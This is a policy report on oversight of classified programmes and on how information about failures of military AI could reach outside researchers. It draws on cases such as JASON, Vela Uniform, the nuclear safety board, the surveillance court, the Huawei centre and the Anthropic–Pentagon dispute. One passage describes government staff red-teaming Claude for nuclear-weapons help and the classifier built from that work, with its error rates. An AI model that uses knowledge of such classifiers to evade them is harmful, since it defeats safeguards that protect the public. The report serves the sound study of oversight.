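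A similar board could decide when to release failures of military AI models. Its choice would often be easier, because an agency gains nothing from a model that leaves doubtful reports out of its summaries. But publishing the failure could show an enemy how to mislead American analysts, and developers cannot always repair a model as reliably as ordinary software. The board could tell the affected suppliers first and publish a general description later.

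### Bringing outside scientists in

Agencies can also show secrets to selected outsiders. JASON, a group of several dozen scientists, mostly university professors, has advised the US government since 1960. Its members hold clearances and choose new members themselves. Each summer they spend several weeks together studying questions from agencies, which pay for the studies.

For a classified study, officials brief the members in a secure building. The members question the officials, do their own calculations and write a report on approved computers. The sponsor decides who may read it. When the members return to their universities, they cannot teach or publish the secret parts, and they may have to submit related writing for government review. Their experience can still guide which open problems they study.

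One JASON idea shows how much delay this can cause. In 1982 the physicist William Happer suggested a way for the Air Force to get sharper pictures of satellites. A laser would light up sodium atoms about 90 kilometres above the ground, creating an artificial star. A computer could then measure how the air distorted the star's light and adjust a flexible mirror to cancel the blur.

Astronomers needed the same method, but the Air Force kept it secret. The French astronomers Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie published a similar proposal in 1985, and others began experiments that partly repeated the Air Force's work. The Air Force released its research in 1991, nine years after Happer's suggestion.

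Sponsors can release findings much faster when publication suits them. In August 1995 the Department of Energy released the unclassified conclusions of a JASON study, which found that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions. President Clinton announced his support for a complete test ban the same month. JASON also warned, in a report on AI for the Pentagon that became public in January 2017, that neural networks were still immature in reliability and accountability, and hard to verify.

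JASON's need for sponsors limits its independence. The Pentagon ended its long-running contract with the group in 2019, and the National Nuclear Security Administration took over as sponsor.

Federally funded research centres offer longer access because their full-time staff can study the same system for years. Their contracts can give them access to both government secrets and companies' confidential data. Sponsors review their work before publication, but some centres publish a great deal. The Pentagon-sponsored Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has run a public service for coordinating warnings about software flaws since 1988, and added a team for AI security incidents in 2023.

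A National Academies study gives outsiders more control. The Academies, a private nonprofit organisation, appoint a committee of unpaid experts, publish their names and send the draft report to independent reviewers. The sponsor does not control the conclusions. If the full report is secret, the Academies normally produce a public version. A study commonly takes a year or two.

The sponsor may still delay publication. In 2007 a committee finished a report on terrorist threats to the electricity grid, and the Department of Homeland Security, which had paid for the study, classified all of it. The public received the report in 2012. An agency that commissions an AI safety study could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on which parts the committee may publish.

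### Vela Uniform and public seismology

Agencies can sometimes get outside help without sharing secrets. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. To verify it, they would have to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, but they had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a small American test called Rainier, conducted in Nevada in 1957.

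The Atomic Energy Commission announced that no instrument more than 250 miles away had detected Rainier. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to about 2,300 miles because of a recording in Alaska. Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that even this recording was doubtful, because it contained many other signals of similar size.

Seismology, the study of earthquakes and other ground vibrations, was too small a field to settle such disputes. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* describes a handful of dedicated workers with few resources. Most observatories lacked properly calibrated instruments, and their paper records rarely left the building.

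In March 1959 a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on better equipment and research, roughly 26 times the $0.7 million the US government had been spending on pure seismology. It proposed a further $12 million a year for two years for explosions to study detection. The government followed the advice on seismology and set up a programme called Vela Uniform, run by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The wider Vela programme also developed satellites to detect explosions above ground, according to DARPA's *Vela*.

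The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. ARPA's yearly seismic research budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979. ARPA gave universities about $6 million a year until 1983.

Part of the money paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. Technicians installed the first station in October 1961 and had about 90 working by the end of 1963. The network eventually had more than 120 stations, mostly outside the United States. Each had the same calibrated instruments and an accurate clock. A central office copied the recordings onto film and supplied them cheaply to anyone who asked.

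University researchers soon found a better way to recognise explosions. Earthquakes and explosions both send waves deep through the Earth and along its surface, but earthquakes usually produce much stronger surface waves. Seismologists measure the two kinds of wave on separate logarithmic magnitude scales. In a comparison from Nevada, earthquakes had surface-wave magnitudes about 0.8 higher than explosions with the same deep-wave magnitude, so their surface waves were about six times (10^0.8) as large.

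Lynn Sykes and colleagues later showed how to combine this comparison of seismic waves with simpler evidence. They could recognise 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes because these were too deep or too far out at sea to be bomb tests, and they identified the rest by comparing the waves.

The research also corrected expert advice. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in China and the Soviet Union would look like a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, researchers knew the true number was close to zero. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, but too late for the original negotiations. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, and countries carried out more than 1,500 over the next three decades.

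Another correction came from comparing test sites. Negotiators had considered banning explosions above magnitude 4.75, which American experts thought meant about 20 kilotons. Later measurements gave these formulas for magnitude *m* and explosive power *Y* in kilotons:

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Main Soviet site: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A seismic magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to a yield of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the Soviet site. The rock at the Soviet site carried the signal better, so a rule based only on Nevada would have restricted the Soviets more than the Americans.

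The Vela network's recordings proved useful well beyond arms control, supporting the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. ARPA stopped paying for the network in 1967, and no other agency fully replaced the money, so the network continued with less support until 1996. That year the United States signed a complete test ban, and *Global Neighborhood Watch* (National Science Foundation, 1996) described how a newer civilian network, funded by the foundation, would contribute stations to the system for verifying the ban.

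The Pentagon could describe the problem publicly without revealing its most sensitive methods, and vibrations from a secret explosion reached instruments in other countries. An error on a classified AI network produces no signal that outsiders can detect, but a similar AI programme could still pay universities to develop ways of catching invented facts in summaries of conflicting documents. Public researchers could test these methods on realistic substitutes for the secret documents, and people with access could test them on the originals and report how much worse the methods performed.

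### A nuclear filter that neither side could fully see

Anthropic and the NNSA did something similar on a small scale. Anthropic wanted to detect people using Claude to help design nuclear weapons, but its staff could not see the classified information that would show which questions were dangerous. The NNSA had that information but could not see users' private conversations.

The partnership began in April 2024. NNSA staff spent about a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for nuclear conversations and announced it in August 2025.

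To test the classifier without exchanging secrets or user data, Anthropic wrote artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA, ran them through the classifier, and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

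The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The 5.2% of dangerous prompts it missed therefore account for all of its errors, which were 3.8% of all labels, so about 73% of the prompts were dangerous (3.8 / 5.2).

That leaves about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is compatible with an actual rate of up to 3/80, or about 3.8%. Even this limit assumes that real conversations resemble the artificial ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used the artificial prompts for both training and testing, which could inflate the results if the two sets were very similar.

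Anthropic then tried the classifier on a share of real conversations. It caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. But when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it wrongly flagged some harmless conversations about them. A second tool that summarised several flagged conversations together gave enough context to recognise these mistakes. Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate for real use.

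The method needed people on both sides who could agree on the right labels. Agreement is easier to reach on a question about bomb design than on an intelligence report whose accuracy nobody will know for months. Still, an agency could use the same exchange to improve a military model. It could describe the types of error it sees, let the developer write unclassified examples, and then check whether a fix also works on real cases.

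| Route | Who decides | What crosses | What is lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth Report | Groves, with the president's approval | An outline of the bomb project and its physics | Most engineering and all the details of bomb design | More than a year to prepare |
| Fusion release | American and British officials | Nearly all research on controlled fusion | Work close to weapon design | More than two years after Kurchatov's lecture |
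| Software flaws | A board of agencies | Details of individual flaws | The number kept secret and the reasons | Weeks, or years if the board first keeps a flaw |
| JASON and research centres | The sponsoring agency | Outside expertise, and some public reports | Secret evidence behind the advice | Months for advice; sometimes years for publication |
| National Academies | The committee, subject to secrecy review | Independent advice and usually a public report | Classified findings | Often one to two years, but five for the grid report |
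| Vela Uniform | ARPA | A public research problem and money | Details of the military's own monitoring | More than two years to the first station; under ten to a reliable method |
| Nuclear classifier | Anthropic and the NNSA | Warning signs, artificial prompts and scores | Nuclear secrets and private conversations | About 16 months |

### What the Pentagon has released about AI

The Pentagon has published some unclassified work on testing AI. In January 2025 its digital and AI office announced the results of an exercise in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models that summarised medical notes or answered patients' questions. The testers reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases, which the office planned to use in building test datasets. In May the NSA and partner agencies published advice on protecting the data that developers use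 to train and run AI.

Public researchers can use this material, especially the idea of asking professionals to test models on their own work. But it does not describe failures on classified networks. Before an account of those failures can be published, someone has to remove the secret details and officials have to approve what remains, which can be slow.

The Pentagon now hopes to speed up such decisions with AI. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of automated classification within six months. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the department will use the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), with the Air Force's top civilian official in charge. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for the department's original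 decisions about what to classify. The Pentagon did not say which AI models it would use.

An Air Force notice in August described problems with the present system, including outdated instructions, frequent over-classification, high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Feinberg's memo argued that slow procedures hold back useful information and reduce public trust. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce errors but also make new ones faster. An enemy might also combine several harmless-looking releases to work out something secret.

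Even a very accurate system could cause harm at the scale of the backlog. Wrongly releasing one page in 10,000 would expose 14,000 pages, and officials could not make them secret again once others had copied them. If the Pentagon responded by setting the system to withhold anything doubtful, reports of AI failures might stay secret for no good reason. Researchers would benefit more if the Pentagon measured both wrongful releases and wrongful withholding, and asked its analysts to write a short unclassified description whenever they recorded an AI error.

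## Overseers with access to secrets and what they achieved

An agency that publishes some of its secrets or invites advisers in can choose what to share, but some overseers have a legal right to see secrets even if the agency objects. Drell's panel of physicists had such access for a few months in 1990, but permanent bodies have longer track records. The most important questions are whether an overseer found serious problems and whether anyone then fixed them.

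### The nuclear facilities board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after accidents at civilian reactors had weakened trust in the Department of Energy's ability to check itself. The board oversees safety at the plants and laboratories that make, dismantle and study nuclear weapons, but not the safety of the weapons' design. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), by Congress's auditors at GAO, counts about 100 such facilities at ten sites.

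By law the board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three can belong to the same party. The board has about 110 staff, roughly two-thirds of them in technical jobs. Some inspectors work permanently at five of the sites.

The law requires the department to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. The board cannot fine anyone or order a plant to close, but it publishes recommendations, and the energy secretary must accept or reject each one in writing and publish the reasons. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) explains that the board can also require the secretary to report on a particular problem.

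One of the board's best-documented successes was at the plutonium building at Los Alamos. In October 2009 the board warned that an earthquake could start a fire there and expose a member of the public to more than 100 times the Department of Energy's guideline dose of 25 rem. By the following July, workers had removed more than 11 tons of combustible material, installed 195 heat-resistant air filters and moved a forklift charger that might have started a fire, according to the department's *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2009-2* (2010).

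The department had already ordered some improvements in 2008, so the board does not deserve all the credit. The calculated dose fell to 189 rem, a fifteenth of the earlier figure, largely because of better assumptions. The old calculation had assumed almost 100 times as much molten plutonium as the building could produce at once.

The department could have cut the dose further, from 189 rem to about 28 rem, by stopping three processes that accounted for 85% of it. It refused because the work was important to national security and it expected such an earthquake less than once in a thousand years.

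The 2010 plan also called for early design work on fire protection for the building's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle plutonium. In June 2026 a glove box there caught fire. Horwath (2026) reports in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that it was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, and that most of the glove boxes still lacked the automatic fire suppression they were supposed to have.

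The board can sometimes get results without a formal recommendation. Its staff found that part of an old plant at Hanford, in Washington State, might collapse in an earthquake, and the department strengthened the roof after talking to them. This is the board's own account, from *Safeguarding DOE’s Defense Nuclear Facilities Against Earthquakes*.

### The dispute over the board's access

In May 2018 the department issued an order that limited the board's access to information. Employees and contractors needed approval from headquarters before answering inspectors' questions. The department said it wanted to separate its role in running and regulating the sites from the board's advisory role. GAO found that the order contained restrictions that were not in the law.

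Congress strengthened the board's right of access in December 2019, and the department softened its order in June 2020. But the new order still let the energy secretary decide that a board staff member did not need particular information, as ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 31 No. 42* pointed out. In 2019, the department also rejected a board recommendation for the first time in about 30 years.

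The dispute returned in March 2026, when two senior officials told the department's field offices not to give the board draft safety rules, and to consult headquarters about any request that might exceed the board's authority. The officials cited a sentence in the law that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions. In an April letter to the energy secretary, the board replied that the next sentence entitles it to any information about weapons that it needs for its work (DNFSB, 2026).

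In July the board told Congress that the department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. DNFSB (2026) calls the access problems "the most significant in its history". For example, the board could not review electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. The department had paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had the authority to ask.

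The department is right that the board only gives advice, and officials may discuss draft rules more freely in private. But under the March memo, the department decides what its own overseer needs to see.

By then the board was also short of members. It needs a quorum of three to issue formal recommendations or hold hearings, and it fell to two members in January 2025. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that another left in October, leaving only Patricia Lee.

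In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked out with the Department of Energy how to review them for sensitive information. President Trump had not announced any nominees to the board, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

The staff have kept working, and in September they reported two narrowly avoided accidents at a nuclear waste site (ExchangeMonitor, *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says*, 2026). But in November the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site, according to Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026).

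### Congress's intelligence committees

In December 1974 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States. A Senate investigation led by Senator Frank Church then found that the NSA had obtained copies of Americans' international telegrams for decades. The Senate created an intelligence committee in 1976, and the House in 1977, to keep a permanent watch on such agencies. The committees can demand documents and help to set budgets, and the agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed".

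The Senate committee's most thorough investigation covered the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of records. In December 2014 the committee published a long summary, concluding that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about how brutal its methods were and how well they worked. In 2015 Congress limited every agency to the methods in the Army's public interrogation manual.

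That law made permanent a rule that President Obama had imposed in 2009, so the investigation did not end the abuse. The investigation also began only after a newspaper reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

The committees knew that the NSA was collecting telephone records but could not discuss it publicly. From 2006, the agency used secret court orders to collect the numbers and times of millions of Americans' calls, but not what people said. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, thought the public would be angry if they found out.

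At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was wrong, but Senate rules barred him from saying so publicly. The public learned about the collection three months later from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

In 2026 the committees still have their powers, and Wyden is still a member. Congress is considering whether to renew Section 702, which lets the agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate warrant for each person.

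### The surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, also in response to Church's findings. The chief justice chooses its 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts. They decide in secret whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance, and usually hear only from the government.

The court allowed the NSA to search its telephone records only for numbers with a reasonable suspected link to terrorism. But every day the agency also compared new records with an "alert list". In January 2009 government lawyers told the court that most numbers on the list had never met that standard. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers (11%) had. The violations had gone on for more than two years.

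Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a critical part of the privacy protections had "never functioned effectively". For about six months, the NSA needed the court's approval for almost every search. The agency explained that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

In 2011 the government also admitted that some of the NSA's equipment collected bundles of internet messages, including messages between people inside the United States. Staff examined a random sample of 50,440 items by hand. Judge John Bates used the sample to estimate that the NSA might be collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year among roughly 26.5 million items from this equipment, or about 1 in 470. Nobody could have estimated that rate without a sample of the real data. Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles were unconstitutional, and the agency changed them within weeks.

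The court's orders were binding, so it could make the NSA change its behaviour without publicity. But it learned of both problems only when the government reported them. It also approved the collection of telephone records for seven years before any of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why this was legal. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court, which heard from both sides, ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection.

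Congress changed the court's procedures that year. Judges can now appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to advise them, and officials have to consider releasing important opinions. Releases are still delayed, however. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EPIC sued in November 2026 for the release of an overdue ruling on Section 702. Congress may therefore vote on renewing the law before the public can read the court's latest findings about it.

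### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes and can see classified records. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. For years it had so few members that the Federation of American Scientists wrote that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board". It got its first full-time chairman in May 2013, days before the Snowden leaks.

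The board's report on the telephone records came out in January 2014. Officials had said that NSA surveillance helped stop 54 terrorist plots, so the board examined the secret case files. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the investigation. In one case, the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali militant group.

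Three of the five members concluded that the programme was illegal and should end, while the other two thought it was lawful. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015. The board's findings undermined the main argument for keeping the programme, but they were only one influence on that decision. A group of presidential advisers had already recommended ending the collection, and the appeals court ruled against it a month before Congress acted.

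The board cannot give agencies orders, and the law does not require them to answer its recommendations. It also depends on the president to fill its seats. It lost its quorum after members left in 2016 and early 2017, although they rushed to finish several classified reports first, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

In January 2025 President Trump fired the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. Only Beth Williams, who had worked in the Justice Department in Trump's first term, remained. In May, Judge Walton, who had criticised the NSA's alert list in 2009, ruled that firing Felten and fellow Democrat Travis LeBlanc was illegal, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported.

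Williams was still the only member in April 2026, when the board published a report supporting Section 702. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Wyden telling people not to "fall for it". The board replied that its rules allow professional staff to write reports without a quorum. The report may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell whether members from the other party would have disagreed, as two members did in 2014.

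The loss of members also matters abroad. LeBlanc told Hendrix in an interview that an agreement letting companies move Europeans' personal data to the United States relied heavily on the board's independent reports.

### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate, with their own staff and access to most of the agency's records. They report to both Congress and the agency head, and often publish an unclassified version of their findings. Some agency heads can stop an investigation on national security grounds, but they have to tell Congress.

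In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to examine how the FBI demanded telephone and bank records without a judge's approval. The report, published in March 2007, found that agents had sent phone companies more than 700 letters requesting records immediately because of an emergency, though often there was none. The FBI banned the letters that month, without anyone having to leak information.

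In 2020, the same office checked 29 FBI applications to spy on Americans, all of which the surveillance court had approved. The auditors compared the applications with the FBI's supporting files, which the judges normally did not see. The FBI could not find the files for four applications, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25. The Justice Department later said that only two of the errors were important and that neither made the surveillance invalid.

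Inspectors general can do little about a programme that nobody tells them about. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly allowed the NSA to collect some communications without court approval. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the programme until August 2002, about ten months after it began. It came under the surveillance court's authority in 2007, after a newspaper revealed part of it.

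In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. In September a judge ruled that the firings were illegal, but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Whistleblowers who use official channels have had mixed results. In 2002 several former NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about Trailblazer, an expensive NSA computer project. The inspector general's December 2004 report supported some of their criticisms, but it stayed secret until 2011, when the government released a heavily censored version. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006. The FBI searched the complainants' homes in 2007 while looking for the source of an unrelated leak.

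Unauthorised disclosures came before the largest reforms described here: the creation of the intelligence committees and the surveillance court, the limits on interrogation, and the end of bulk collection of telephone records. But the NSA corrected its alert list and the FBI stopped its emergency letters without a leak. Overseers working in secret could often make an agency follow a programme's rules but were less successful at getting anyone to reconsider whether the programme should exist.

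Leaks are a damaging substitute for that debate. Snowden's documents also described spying on foreign governments, so they exposed methods that had little to do with Americans' privacy.

### Britain's Huawei centre and technology panel

British phone companies began buying equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in the 2000s, and officials worried that China might use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury. Huawei paid for it, but the staff held British security clearances and worked under the guidance of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. They examined Huawei's source code in a secure building. From 2015 an oversight board, led by a senior GCHQ official, published its findings every year.

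The centre's engineers found serious faults. The 2019 report describes one product that contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. If someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers might repair one copy and miss the others. The same product copied data by unsafe methods in more than 600 places, although programmers were supposed to avoid those methods under Huawei's own rules. The officials blamed poor engineering for these faults and did not think the Chinese state had caused them.

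The published criticism made the problem hard for Huawei to deny, and the company promised to spend $2 billion improving its software. But a year later the oversight board still saw little sign of better code. The board's first three reports had been reassuring, so the centre took years to recognise how bad the problem was.

The centre found it especially hard to show that it was examining the right software. Equipment runs machine code produced from source code, so the centre tried to rebuild Huawei's products from the source code and compare the result with what customers had installed. Huawei's build process was so disorganised that for years the two did not reliably match. An inspector of a classified AI system would similarly need to confirm that the model under test is the one in use.

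In July 2020 Britain banned new Huawei equipment from its 5G networks and told companies to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to use unfamiliar chips, but the oversight board's reports had already weakened the case for trusting the company. The board's 2021 report appears to be the last it published, and the centre has less to do as companies remove the equipment.

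Britain has also tried to give its surveillance judges technical help. A 2016 law created the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office approves and inspects surveillance, and a Technology Advisory Panel to advise the commissioner. The panel's part-time scientists and engineers can see secret information, and they explain what new technology can do and how agencies could use it with less harm to privacy.

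The panel's effect is hard to judge because most of its advice is confidential. One publicly known achievement is a 2018 conference where it brought in outside researchers to discuss how to measure intrusions on privacy. But the commissioner's office learned that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, was storing some personal data without proper safeguards only when MI5 reported it in February 2019. A tribunal later found that the failures dated back to 2014, before the panel existed. The law still provides for the panel in 2026.

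### Which features go with success

| Body | Access | Technical staff | Right to publish | Who appoints it | Must the agency respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities board | Broad by law, but now in dispute | About 70, some permanently on site | Yes, for unclassified findings | President and Senate | Yes, in writing and in public |
| Intelligence committees | Broad, but agencies tell only a few leaders about some operations | Few | Usually only with the government's agreement | Party leaders in Congress | No general duty, but Congress controls budgets |
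| Surveillance court | Mainly what the government submits | Few; outside experts since 2015 | After officials remove secrets | Chief justice | Yes, its orders are binding |
| Privacy board | Broad by law | Few | Yes, after officials remove secrets | President and Senate | No |
| Inspectors general | Most of their own agency's records | Auditors and some specialists | Often, after officials remove secrets | President and Senate at large agencies | Usually, but the agency can reject the advice |
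| Huawei centre | Huawei's source code | Most of the staff | Yes, through its oversight board | Huawei and GCHQ | No, but Huawei needed customers' trust |
| Technology Advisory Panel | Secret information it needs | All members are experts, but part-time | Very little | The commissioner | No |

Overseers found problems for themselves when they had technical staff who could examine the real system, such as the inspectors at nuclear sites and the engineers in Banbury. The surveillance court had no such staff and no access to the NSA's systems, so it depended on the agency to admit its own mistakes.

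Overseers needed pressure to get problems fixed. The court could give orders, and the nuclear board could require the energy secretary to respond publicly. Huawei risked losing sales. The privacy board had no such power, but it published its report when Congress was already under pressure to act. A duty to respond can fail if nobody enforces it, as it did in 2026 when the Department of Energy missed the nuclear board's deadlines.

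How members are appointed seems to matter most for whether a body can keep working. Both boards that depend on the president for new members lost their quorums in January 2025, one through firings and the other when a member's term ended. The surveillance court avoided this problem because the chief justice can replace its judges without the president or the Senate.

These patterns are only suggestive. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only seven bodies. Most of the bodies also differ in several features at once, so it is hard to tell which feature affected what they achieved.

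The cases are also well known because something about them became public. There may be no public record when an overseer quietly persuades an agency to fix a fault, or when an overseer misses one. Congress may also give overseers stronger powers in areas where it already wants change, in which case some of their success would be due to Congress's interest rather than to those powers.

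## Checks on classified military AI in the United States

No independent board inspects the AI models on American classified networks the way the nuclear facilities board inspects plutonium plants. The Pentagon follows rules that it mostly writes itself, a small office tests some of its systems, and Congress receives reports. Suppliers can also put limits in their contracts, as Anthropic tried to do. By the end of 2026, Anthropic had lost nearly all its classified work, and two courts had disagreed about whether the government had punished it illegally.

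### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban these weapons.

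Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when the military has an urgent need.

Patel objects that the directive does not define "appropriate" or specify who decides what it means. It also does not settle who is accountable if a weapon causes damage that violates the laws of war. The directive has little effect on most uses of language models. Software that only recommends targets does not need the two senior reviews, even if officers approve its recommendations within seconds.

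OpenAI's contract of February 2026 cites the 2023 version, so the directive was still in force then. But it is a Pentagon policy, not a law, so the defense secretary can change it. Congress requires only that the secretary report any change within 30 days.

### The 2024 memorandum

In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It also barred them from circulating intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning readers.

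The false report about the Chinese ship broke the last of these rules if the analyst relied on a chatbot alone and did not tell readers. A warning might have led someone to check the cargo before troops prepared to board.

Agencies had to assess the risks of other "high-impact" uses, test the systems in realistic conditions and monitor them afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps for a particular use by giving written reasons. Patel notes that these officers are supposed to promote AI as well as ensure its safety, which gives them a reason to grant waivers. Agencies also had to list their high-impact systems every year, but not publicly. Patel suggests publishing unclassified summaries, as the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security already do for some of their AI.

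It is unclear how much force the memorandum still has. Biden issued it under a broader AI order. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and told officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Patel still treated the memorandum as a basis for oversight that July. But in a January 2026 strategy, Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" about responsible AI, and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Agencies could stop following the memorandum without the public noticing, because the lists and waivers are secret.

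### The test office and Congress

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because many members did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office checks whether equipment works in realistic conditions, and its director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year.

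The services and the Pentagon's AI office still run their own tests, so the cut did not end military testing, but it weakened the testers most independent of the people buying the equipment. Those testers also have little time to test AI, because Hegseth's 2026 strategy called for the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. If eight suppliers each released four models a year, the military would have 32 to test, and the testing office's 46 people also oversee tests of aircraft, ships and missiles.

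Congress has mostly asked for reports and set up new groups. Its defence law of December 2024 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence law that Trump signed a year later requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. It also set up a committee to study more advanced AI and a team to develop a common method of assessing models. The team has until June 2027 to develop the method, more than a year after US forces began using AI in the war with Iran.

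### How the Anthropic dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in its August ruling.

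Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The Pentagon could test this second reason for itself, because it is a claim about the model's performance.

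In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to accept.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude as either too dangerous to use or essential.

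Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

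In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. His objection was reasonable, because a commander may not have time to call a supplier mid-operation.

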